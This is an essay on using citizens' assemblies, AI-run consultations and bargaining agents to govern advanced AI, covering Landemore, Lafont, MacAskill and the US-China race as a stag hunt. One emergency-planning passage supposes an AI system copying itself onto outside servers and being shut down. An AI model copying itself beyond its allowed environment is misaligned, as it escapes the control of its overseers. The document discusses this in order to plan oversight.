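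The argument about fixed values applies only partly to institutions. Developers could fix an AI's commitment to honest advice and to respect for lawful public decisions while leaving open how the public makes those decisions. Such an AI could still help design an assembly later. But if developers also fixed a particular view of fairness, that view would influence every procedure the AI recommended, and citizens would have had no say in it.

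The half of the argument about obedience carries over much better. An obedient AI would design an excellent assembly if its owner asked for one, but an owner with unchecked power has little reason to ask. So some check on the people who command the AI has to come first, though courts, legislatures or a licensing body might provide it instead of a citizens' assembly. The argument concerns only superintelligence, so it does not rule out delaying an assembly by two years to use better translation and summarising tools.

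### Agents that bargain instead of citizens who deliberate

A more radical possibility is that AI agents will strike deals on people's behalf, making many collective decisions unnecessary. This idea probably comes from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay that Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who harm one another could settle the matter through private deals if bargaining were easy. In practice, *transaction costs* hinder such deals. These are the time, money and effort needed to find the people affected, negotiate with them and enforce what they agree.

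Krier gives the example of a delivery truck choosing its route. In an illustrative version, the truck can drive down a street of 40 homes or take a detour that costs the firm £6. Its fumes would do 10p of harm to each of 39 households and £4.10 to the last, where a child has asthma. The total harm is £8, so the detour is better by £2. If the firm has a right to use the street, the residents could offer it £7 to stay away, and both sides would gain. But if contacting each household takes 25p worth of somebody's time, organising the offer costs £10, so nobody does it and the truck takes the street. Personal AI agents that know their users' wishes could make the deal instantly for almost nothing.

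If the residents instead have a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them at least £8 to use the street, so it takes the detour. With free bargaining, the truck takes the same route under either rule, but the residents are £7 poorer under the rule that favours the firm. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, finds the same pattern in Coase's story of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. The herd ends at three steers whoever holds the right, and only the direction of payment changes.

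Even the truck's route can depend on what people start with. If the family with the asthmatic child can afford only £1, the street raises at most £4.90 and the truck drives through. Krier accepts that starting positions matter, since a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. He calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice that belongs to democratic politics, and he wants some community decisions to give each person equal weight regardless of wealth.

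Krier never says that assemblies become unnecessary. He keeps a state that enforces contracts, protects basic rights and forbids actions too dangerous to price, such as making a pandemic pathogen. Others share the hope for bargaining agents without concluding that bargaining could replace public deliberation, a claim that extends their work. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate for people, and *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will cut transaction costs sharply in digital markets.

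The extension has some appeal for local nuisances. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI delegates could exchange secrets, output only the agreed deal and forget the rest, which would allow bargains that people now avoid for fear of weakening their negotiating position. The extension is much less suited to decisions about advanced AI. A dangerous system may put billions of people at risk, and many of them have little to offer its owner. Krier also concedes that rulers cannot make fully credible deals with their subjects, because no outside body can enforce a contract against the state.

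Bargaining may also favour people with better agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their loss.

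*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that stronger models bargained better, both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found an exception in simulated supply contracts, where one buyer's expected profit was $2,059 with GPT-5.2 and $2,782 with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 tended towards balanced deals. A more capable agent therefore does not always get more for its user, but the choice of agent affects what people get. Krier proposes that governments or charities provide everyone with a basic agent, on the model of public defenders, which would narrow the gap in bargaining skill but not the gap in wealth.

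This alternative to public deliberation itself requires public decisions soon. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms already block users' agents, often in secret, under rules that predate such agents. The paper calls for an open debate about what access agents should have before private companies settle the matter. Citizens could hardly leave that debate to their agents, because it concerns how much power those agents should have.

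### Fixing a bad design too early

The best remaining reason to wait is that an early institution may be badly designed and hard to change. A commenter in the forum discussion *institution design for exponential technology* points out that the tools for keeping a technology safe depend on what the technology is like and how easily others can copy it. Legislators in 2026 can't know either of these things about the AI of 2030. They might, for instance, require a human expert to give every briefing in person, and find a few years later that this was the slowest part of the process.

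People who want to build institutions early say that first choices persist. The same claim gives others a reason to wait, since a bad design could persist too. That risk depends on the institution. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the constitution of a world government, enforced by AI, could last for an extremely long time, so rushing to write one would be reckless. The risk is close to zero for a single advisory assembly with a fixed budget and an end date, because the government can decline to hold another if it goes badly.

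Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. MacAskill reports that other countries were more willing to join the satellite project Intelsat because its first agreements were only interim. He suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, so that it came up for review sooner if AI development sped up. Even with an expiry date, a botched trial assembly may put voters and politicians off the next one, which is a reason to start with a modest question and a competent organiser.

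Governments could also establish an assembly's authority now and choose its methods later. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A parliament could pass a law that convenes an assembly when the trigger is met and requires ministers to respond to its conclusions, but leaves its methods open until then. The assembly could then use the best tools available, provided that somebody could organise it fast enough.

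## The case for a fast consultation now and slower assemblies later

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who designs citizens' assemblies, would begin at once with an online consultation run by AI models. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had instead called for citizens chosen by lottery to help govern AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in August 2026, Landemore still prefers in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, if a few years remain. She proposes the faster consultation because there may be less time than that.

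### From chatbot interviews to a global assembly

In the consultation, AI models would ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. The models would then merge the answers into a short statement of principles that most people could accept, which Landemore calls a global constitution for AI. She thinks an interim draft could be ready within months. Reporting the results by region could show, for example, whether Westerners cared most about individual privacy while Africans and Indians cared more about development and control of their own data.

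The consultation is fast and can reach many people, but each person talks only to a machine. Landemore's next stage is a global online deliberation in which people talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators. They would test the draft, replace some of its recommendations and check the models' reasons against their own. The last stage is local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

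Suppose 80% of people in the consultation say that AI should never make the final decision about a patient's treatment. In the online discussion, a woman from a district without a doctor points out that under this rule, her neighbours would get no decision at all, and her group adds an exception for such places. The consultation alone would probably have missed this exception. A national assembly then spends a weekend with doctors, patients and lawyers working out who is liable when an AI decision made under the exception goes wrong.

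This order also works better if timelines are short. If the decisive period for AI has a 50% chance of beginning in any given year, a draft that takes six months has a 71% chance of being ready in time, compared with 6% for a body that takes four years.

Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, supports the plan, though he is not an independent judge because his magazine published the essay proposing it. He writes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform hosted by the state government, is in effect already running the plan's online stage, on AI's impact on work and society. The platform is better evidence than his endorsement, but organising a consultation in one state is far easier than organising one for the world.

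### Why AI companies would run it, and what could go wrong

Landemore would use the companies' platforms because nobody else can reach so many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta reported a billion for Meta AI, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. She appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and cites those companies' earlier consultations as proof of concept. Governments would provide official standing, money and a commitment to act on the results.

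She admits that the users may not represent humanity. Even if nobody used more than one of the three services, their users would make up only about 35% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose 60% of users favour some rule and 40% of everyone else does. Worldwide support is then 47%, but the consultation would find 60% whether it interviewed ten million users or all of them. Weighting the answers by country, age and sex corrects only for those traits, just as an assembly's quotas correct only for the traits they cover.

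Landemore replies that every constitution people now accept as legitimate began with exclusions at least as serious, since men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected those exclusions. That is true, but the correction can be slow. American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution took effect for an amendment guaranteeing them the vote, and a plan motivated by urgency can't count on having that long.

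The models that merge the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with World Values Survey data from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A model with unusual values might still summarise other people's views accurately, so the finding doesn't prove that the summaries would be biased, but it is a reason to test them. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. But if the models share a bias, their agreement will not reveal it. A more direct check would be to show the draft to a random sample of people, including non-users, and ask whether they accept it.

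Company control is harder to fix. The consultation would ask who should govern AI, and the firms running it would have a stake in the answer. A company could slant the result without altering any replies, by asking "What should AI do for you?" and leaving out "Should anyone build more powerful AI at all?" Landemore concedes that a few labs would control even a team of debating models. Outside supervision would help, but *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation well.

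Her main safeguard is the United Nations, which would convene the final assembly and keep the companies from controlling the process. The UN has some of the institutions this would need. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. But the UN would come in at the end, after the companies had chosen the first questions and written the first draft.

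No court could enforce the finished text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which many signatories violate daily. She expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. This might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad to take part, but it would threaten the United States much less, because US companies design most of the advanced ones.

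### The AI race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a company or country ahead in AI might slow down if citizens asked, because it may already want to and lack only the assurance that its rivals will too. Within hours of Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. "Pacing", the word they use, needs a definition before anyone can check whether it is happening. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability.

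Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying China would win, so ending the international race would also remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a *stag hunt*, though many people would call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In the Jean-Jacques Rousseau story that gives the stag hunt its name, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts that the others will stay. In the illustrative table below, the first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

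| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States thinks China will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pacing is better when *q* is above two-thirds. The same holds for China, so both sides may pace or both may race, depending on how much they trust each other.

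This result depends on racing alone being worth 3. If it is worth 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance, then the expected payoff from racing is 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* at every level of trust. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurance alone achieves nothing.

MacAskill describes the race in this second way in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, but adds that the two countries would play the game repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier. With these payoffs, if one betrayal ends cooperation for good, pacing is worthwhile as long as each side thinks there is at least a one in three chance of another round. An intelligence explosion could push the chance below that, because a country that gets far enough ahead would not need to fear retaliation.

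The evidence on whether leaders want a joint slowdown is mixed. MacAskill expects most of them to want a slower explosion, because an economy that doubles every six months would threaten whoever is in power. But *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. He may have been bargaining, but if he meant it, his government does not want a joint slowdown.

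Landemore and Tang say that even in a true stag hunt, assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which helps with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to rely on the evaluators. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

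Such an assembly could not supply the assurance, because a hundred people chosen by lottery can't inspect a data centre. Suppose each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is pacing, and inspectors who never raise a false alarm report no violations. If the inspectors miss 40% of violations, their report raises the chance to 71%, which is enough to justify pacing in the first table. If they miss 60%, the chance rises only to 63%, which is not enough. Inspectors therefore have to catch more than half of all violations, and to do that they need legal access, which governments can grant through a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

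An assembly could still set the thresholds instead of the companies, hear from the inspectors and publish their findings. But both governments would have to trust it. If seats followed population, a global assembly of 100 would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. Washington might not accept that split, and might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. An assembly therefore looks more useful for deciding what pacing should mean than for convincing either government that the other is doing it.

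### What to leave to experts

Xiyue, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates these tasks more systematically in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026). Xiyue would have assemblies decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, which benefits from slow, careful discussion. The model is the French climate convention, which turned an emissions target into concrete proposals. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and expertise and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

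Emergencies need both speed and public consent. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, that officials act quickly within them, and that an assembly later review whether the officials acted legitimately. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto outside servers. Under limits that an assembly proposed and parliament enacted the year before, the regulator may shut down the developer's service for 72 hours but needs parliament's approval to extend the shutdown. Engineers find out what happened, and officials order the shutdown. Months later, citizens examine whether the officials kept to the limits and whether the limits were sensible.

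This answers the complaint that assemblies are too slow for a crisis, if someone holds one beforehand. But it doesn't completely separate values from expertise. Members asked how much risk they would accept need an estimate of the risk, and they may answer differently if experts put it at 1% rather than 10%. The secrecy that keeps citizens out of the diagnosis is also a problem for the review, because members cannot judge a decision fairly without knowing what the officials knew. A small group of members with security clearance could see the full file, but the others would have to trust that group's account.

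### A convention that meets when AI takes off

A trigger agreed in advance could also start negotiations between governments. MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in January 2026, proposes that the United States commit to pausing frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion begins. An expert panel would decide when it had begun, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the pause, a convention would draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal the trained models.

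MacAskill argues that a declared starting point would be easier for politicians to act on than a gradual acceleration. Delegates to a planned convention would also understand the situation better than anyone does now, and would have better AI to help them. The plan would give researchers a reason to draft proposals beforehand.

The plan suits only a narrow range of speeds of AI progress. If AI took off within days, the convention would meet too late, and if AI improved slowly, ordinary politics could be enough. MacAskill's best guess is that the takeoff would last months or a few years, with the United States more than a month ahead of its rivals. The panel might also declare an explosion that never came, which would make a second pause harder to win. And the United States might ignore the treaties once it was powerful enough. MacAskill replies that the treaties could include ways to enforce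 them, such as moving further development into an international project. He presents the plan as a rough sketch and does not intend to develop it further.

He also expects the United States to have the final say, and he gives ordinary citizens no role. Landemore's consultation could give delegates a first statement of what the public wants. An assembly could even meet during the month-long pause, since the OECD's minimum is four days, but organisers would have to draw its members and prepare its briefings beforehand.

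### Drafts that expire

Landemore accepts that her first draft could become fixed without being properly examined. She says that, if there is enough time, the slower stages will "simply take over" before that happens. The plan doesn't guarantee this, since the companies could pay for the consultation, advertise the result and lose interest in the later stages. Landemore also asks Anthropic to invite public input on the next revision of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its model. If the draft shaped Claude and Claude then facilitated the later discussions, the draft would influence how people reviewed it.

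One remedy is MacAskill's proposal that laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed. It matters a great deal whether the term is measured in years or in computation. Suppose a law expires once the world has done as much computation as it would in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, and the share of it in use stays the same, the law comes up for renewal in a little over three years.

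Even three years may be too long for Landemore's draft, which could instead be set to lapse after 18 months unless an assembly chosen by lottery renewed it. That would give any company that wanted to keep citing the draft a reason to support the assembly. But if the assembly never met, the draft would lapse, perhaps just when people needed it. Landemore wants an early text so that people have something if transformative AI arrives soon.

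MacAskill finds temporary terms most compelling where people do not yet know the right answer, as with the rights of AIs or the use of resources in space. They work badly for bargains that rivals will make only while nobody knows who will win. If the United States and China promised to share the gains from superintelligence for five years at a time, the winner could decline to renew. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* favours allowing at least some lasting deals of this kind, with a cap on how much of the future anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived.

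## The case against relying on citizens' assemblies

Some critics would not rely on citizens' assemblies at all, even if a country set them up early and AI helped to run them well. Cristina Lafont (2020) makes the fullest philosophical case in *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She favours public deliberation and objects to assemblies with binding power because they let a society skip most of it. A few hundred people study a question, and everyone else must abide by a decision whose reasons they have never weighed.

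Lafont's *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) contains a compact version of the argument. It has six steps:

1. People govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under as their own, for reasons that their fellow citizens have given them.
2. Supporters of a binding mini-public can defend it by the quality of its judgement or by its resemblance to the public.
3. Quality alone gives no reason to choose ordinary citizens. Experts might do better, and so might a panel that included foreigners or left out people with a bias. It would also be hard to explain why the uninformed public should vote in elections.
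4. Resemblance does not last. Members start out thinking like the public, but deliberation changes their views, which is the reason for holding it.
5. Members also disagree with one another. A citizen outside cannot assume that she would have joined the majority, because the minority heard the same evidence.
6. She therefore has no reason to expect the decision to match what she would have concluded. She can obey it, but she cannot endorse it as her own.

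Lafont concludes that binding mini-publics would make a political system less democratic, even if its decisions improved.

Lafont calls the attitude in the last step *blind deference*. The term excludes ordinary delegation, which she accepts in her reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). A voter defers blindly if she picks a party by tossing a coin, but not if she picks one that shares her values, even if she knows nothing about pensions. Lafont thinks blind deference is undemocratic even when people consent to it, because people who let a dictator decide everything do not live in a democracy, even if they can take the power back later.

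Lafont also doubts that shortcuts work. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a commission, partly representative of the public, to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit a horrific crime to win harsher sentences. Lafont replies that politicians can exploit the death penalty in the United States, where people are still divided over it, but would fail in Europe, where most people have settled against it. A commission would leave the public as easy to stir up as before. A party could similarly undo an assembly's ban on some AI system at the next election by promising voters the medicines or jobs that the system might bring.

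Lafont grants, for the sake of argument, that a lottery can produce a fair likeness of the public, but the political scientist Christopher Achen disputes this. In a 2022 symposium on Landemore's work, he points out that 80% of the people drawn for an Icelandic assembly refused to take part, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than twice their proportionate share of the seats. Landemore replies that quotas, pay and childcare reduce the distortion, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. Her comparison matters if the choice is between an assembly and a parliament, but it gives less support to an assembly's claim to speak for the public, because voters can at least remove a legislator who is unlike them.

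### How much of Lafont's objection survives

Fishkin answers that outsiders can learn why members changed their minds. In 2011 Japan was considering a pension system built on individual investment funds. Support for it fell from 69% to 29% in a deliberative poll, which he attributes mainly to participants realising that they would carry the investment risk themselves. A government has to follow some majority, and he thinks it should prefer the one that understood the plan, just as a court waits until after the trial to count the jury's vote.

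The Japanese figures also suggest that "blind" is too strong a word. At least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58%, changed their minds. An outsider who backed the plan and knew of no relevant difference between herself and its other supporters would more likely than not have changed her mind too if she had taken part. Lafont says that deference stops being blind once a person has some reason to expect agreement. That reason is strong if an assembly divides 80 to 20 and very weak if it divides 52 to 48. The overall split is also a poor guide for people who know they are unusual. If 80% of an assembly supported a measure but only a third of its religious members did, a religious outsider should expect that she would have opposed it.

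Lafont also argues that expecting to agree with a decision is different from understanding it, and a high probability of agreement does not answer this objection. Suppose an assembly votes to require licences for advanced AI systems. Its members may fear accidents, or they may want to limit the power of a few companies. Someone who knows only the result cannot tell whether a small charity's model should need a licence, or whether the decision fits her other beliefs. Fishkin's answer works only if the assembly's reasons reach her and she has time to consider them.

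*Open Democracy* (Landemore 2020) defends a system in which assemblies chosen by lottery do most of the law-making, while citizens keep the right to propose laws and to force a vote on existing ones. In the symposium, Landemore adds that the system needs mass referendums, which bring in everyone else, to be legitimate. Lafont objects that voters who have not followed an assembly's discussion will decide on the same uninformed opinions they held before. If they copy its recommendation instead, the result exaggerates public support. In Lafont's example, a proposal wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no view of their own copy the assembly. About 43% of all voters would have to do this, and the losing side would face an apparent consensus that did not exist.

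Fishkin's more ambitious answer is Deliberation Day, which he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004. On a national holiday, the state would pay every voter to attend a local meeting of about 500 people, modelled on a deliberative poll. If nearly everyone took part, few people would be left to defer to the conclusions of those who had. A country with 50 million voters would need 100,000 meetings. Fishkin hopes that online sessions with automated moderators can make this affordable, but no country had tried Deliberation Day when he answered Lafont in 2020.

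Lafont's objection is therefore strong against assemblies with binding power and much weaker against advisory ones, which she supports. She suggests that a minority could use a mini-public to reopen a debate the majority thought closed, by showing that a representative sample came round to the minority's view after hearing the evidence. She would also use mini-publics where the public has not yet formed an opinion, as on many questions about AI. In both cases, the result should start a public debate rather than settle it. An AI company that presented an assembly's report as the public's own view would be making the claim Lafont rejects.

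This advisory role also takes time to establish. Lafont notes that mini-publics are useful to citizens only if citizens know roughly how they work, including the lottery, the balanced briefings and the moderators. Few people know this today. And if lasting decisions require most of the public to change its mind, as she believes, that will take longer than organising an assembly. Her argument gives people who expect transformative AI soon a reason to start a broad public debate now, but it offers no faster substitute if there is too little time for that debate.

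### Who sets the question and picks the answers

Whoever commissions an assembly chooses its question, and the organisers choose its experts and facilitators. These choices can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. For example, if four of the five speakers at an assembly on AI in hospitals build or sell medical software, members may never hear about the failures that nurses see.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen raises a related worry in the Mansbridge symposium. Much political change begins with people who say that something is wrong but have no proposal for fixing it. Critics often asked opponents of the Vietnam War for their plan to end it, and Cohen thinks the opponents were right to answer that they did not need one. An assembly has to produce practical recommendations by a deadline. If governments came to treat assemblies as the proper place for public concern about AI, they could dismiss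 protesters who had no recommendations.

Politicians also choose what to do with the results. Achen argues that Irish politicians used citizens' assemblies to take the blame for crossing the Catholic Church on abortion and gay marriage, when polls already showed majorities for change. On abortion, he adds, the referendum left out the detailed recommendations and only asked voters to let parliament legislate. Landemore replies that self-interest had kept those politicians from acting for decades, so the assemblies made a difference. Both accounts can be true. An assembly can give cover to ministers who want to regulate AI and are afraid to, but the Irish example gives no reason to think it will get unwilling ministers to act.

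Selective adoption also makes success hard to measure. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, and a minister accepts the 12 that were already government policy. The acceptance rate is 60%, but the assembly has changed no policy. Landemore cites an OECD finding that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of 55 cases, but such a figure cannot distinguish recommendations that influenced the authorities from those they already agreed with.

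The problem is worse when an AI company runs the process. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes assemblies. She welcomed consultations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as building blocks, but said that the companies controlled the agenda and did not have to follow the results. She also criticised online-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who knew nothing about AI. She asked whether a process can oversee the organisation that commissions it, or only gives it legitimacy.

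Organisers can reduce their own influence by letting members rewrite the question, giving rival groups an equal say in choosing speakers, and publishing the briefing material before the first session. A law can require ministers to list which accepted recommendations were already policy. These safeguards make manipulation easier to see, but somebody still has to choose the people who enforce them.

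### Speed and technical knowledge

A practical version of Lafont's argument about quality is that, on a complex subject, specialists with years of experience seem a better choice than laypeople with a few days of briefings. Achen adds that psychologists have documented many ways groups reason badly, including *groupthink*, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He says writers on deliberative democracy rarely engage with that research. Landemore cites studies in which well-run deliberation improved participants' knowledge and led them to change their minds in response to reasons, so the dispute is largely about evidence.

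The legal scholar Ethan Leib offers a narrower criticism in the same symposium. He argues that juries show ordinary people can do well on a single, tightly structured question when a judge keeps them to their task, but not that they can handle open-ended policy. By Leib's reasoning, "May schools use facial recognition?" suits an assembly much better than "How should the country govern AI?" He would also have members swear an oath to act for the public, because many participants in France's climate convention said they spoke only for themselves.

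Assemblies on AI face a further difficulty, because technical rules go out of date quickly. Suppose an assembly recommends a licence for any system that needs more than five units of computing power to run, in order to cover a dangerous system that needs ten. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, then a year later an equally dangerous system will need only one unit and escape the rule. The assembly could instead state its aim, such as a licence for any system that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and let a regulator update the tests. That is sensible, but it gives technical staff a good deal of power over what the assembly's decision means in practice.

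Assembly members also usually cannot see classified estimates of what a rival country's systems can do. Xiyue's plan to have citizens set limits in advance helps with speed but not secrecy. But most elected politicians are laypeople too, and Chwalisz points out that a handful of private firms hold much of the expertise. This lack of expertise is therefore a reason to give any public body independent technical staff. It counts against assemblies in particular only because their members have days to learn, while legislators have years.

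### Advice without power

Even an informed and fairly run assembly may have no effect. Under suitable laws, a regulator can stop a company from releasing a product and a court can make it hand over documents, but an advisory assembly can do neither. Reformers have limited time and political goodwill, so a sceptic would devote both to legislatures, regulators and courts.

This alternative assumes that those institutions serve the public. Lafont cites research by Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, who found that the opinions of most Americans have very little influence on policy. Policies match what most people want only when a powerful few want the same thing. Lafont concludes that the United States is technically an oligarchy. Even if that conclusion goes too far, there is reason to doubt that a legislature left to itself would write strict rules for wealthy AI companies. Public pressure would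 help, and an assembly is one way to inform it.

The sceptics also raise opposing objections to binding and advisory assemblies. Outsiders are expected to defer to a binding assembly, while officials can ignore an advisory one. A law could avoid both problems by letting an assembly force a response but not make the final decision. For example, the assembly might put a bill before parliament, which would have to debate it and vote within 90 days. Landemore describes a milder rule in Mongolia, where a 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before any constitutional amendment. For ordinary law-making, she would go much further and transfer serious power from elected bodies to assemblies. She warns that adding assemblies without limiting parliaments could produce paralysis and rival claims to legitimacy.

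An assembly's right to force a vote is only as useful as the powers of the body that votes. If the most capable AI systems belong to companies in another country, a national parliament can restrict their use at home but has little say over how those companies develop them.

### One global assembly or many local ones

Landemore's plan for AI ends in a global citizens' assembly. Chwalisz and Stefaan Verhulst, who studies data governance, put more weight on *AI localism*, in which cities and regions make their own rules for AI. According to DemocracyNext, more than 150 examples exist, including city assessments of the risks of algorithms and public consultations on AI in local services. Chwalisz argues that local governments know their own circumstances, earn trust by being close to residents, and can test a rule and change it quickly. Global bodies mostly issue general, nonbinding principles.

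Holding assemblies locally partly answers the objection that they lack power. A city council that runs schools can ban facial recognition in them the week after an assembly recommends it. Local assemblies are also cheaper, so a country can hold many and learn from the failures. But the number of examples is not evidence of how many worked, or of how many chose their members by lottery.

Local control works much better for decisions about where people use AI than for decisions about what companies build. If 150 cities refused to buy a dangerous model, its developer could still sell it elsewhere, and an accident could harm people in all 150. The decisions that make transformative AI urgent, such as who controls the most capable systems, are mostly national or international. Chwalisz partly accepts this, since she wants local rules to enrich international coordination, not replace it. Landemore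 wants national and local assemblies before the global one. They differ mainly over where to put limited effort first. Local assemblies can affect decisions sooner, but nobody has shown that a hundred of them would together influence a frontier laboratory.

### Civic skills as a reason to deliberate

All these objections judge an assembly by its recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that assemblies also train their members. It lists seven "muscles", or capacities that grow with practice and weaken without it: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (which includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. On this view, members may become better able to take part in public life even if the government ignores their assembly.

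The argument also applies to plans to hand deliberation to AI. Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer between tools that strengthen an ability and tools that replace it. If organisers present a language model's summary of a discussion to the group as "what you said", members lose the work of finding a shared position, but they still do that work if they treat the summary as a rough draft and revise it. Live translation helps people talk to one another, while an AI representative that argues in a person's absence gives that person no practice at deliberating. A fast consultation could therefore produce a good statement of public opinion without improving the public's ability to form one.

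The evidence for this is thin. Chwalisz and colleagues cite research suggesting that assemblies reduce polarisation, build trust and reconnect people with politics, but these are effects of assemblies as a whole. They don't show whether members lose anything when software does part of the work. The paper presents its claim that decisions are more legitimate when people exercise these capacities as a hypothesis, and leaves measuring the capacities to future research.

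Mini-publics have also involved so few people that the effect on a national electorate would be tiny even if every member had become a model citizen. Chwalisz and colleagues want deliberation in schools, workplaces and other organisations too, which could reach far more people but would take years to spread. Testing the claim about AI directly would be much quicker. Researchers could give some assemblies an AI-written draft, have others write their own, and compare how well each group's members handled a new question six months later.

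## What past citizens' assemblies took and what came of them

Governments have held citizens' assemblies for more than twenty years, so there is a record of how long they took and what came of them. Česnulaitytė traces the model to Canada, where British Columbia held the first in 2004.

### Electoral reform in Canada

In 1996 the British Columbia Liberals won more votes than the governing New Democrats and still lost the provincial election. During the campaign for the May 2001 election, they promised a citizens' assembly on the voting system, and they won 77 of the 79 seats. Designing the assembly and getting the legislature's approval took until spring 2003. The assembly had 160 members and a chair, with a man and a woman from every district and two Indigenous members. From January 2004 the members studied electoral systems on weekends, and in early summer they held 50 public hearings around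 the province. In October they voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members.

The government had promised a referendum on whatever the assembly proposed. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the change, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the government required 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum on the same proposal in 2009, support fell to 39%. The assembly had disbanded more than four years earlier, and many voters had probably forgotten it or never heard of it.

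Ontario's premier, Dalton McGuinty, announced a similar assembly in November 2004. Its 103 members, one from each district, met from September 2006 to April 2007 and voted 94 to 8 for a mixed system, in which each voter chooses a local representative and a party. The referendum that October had the same 60% threshold, and only 37% of voters supported the proposal.

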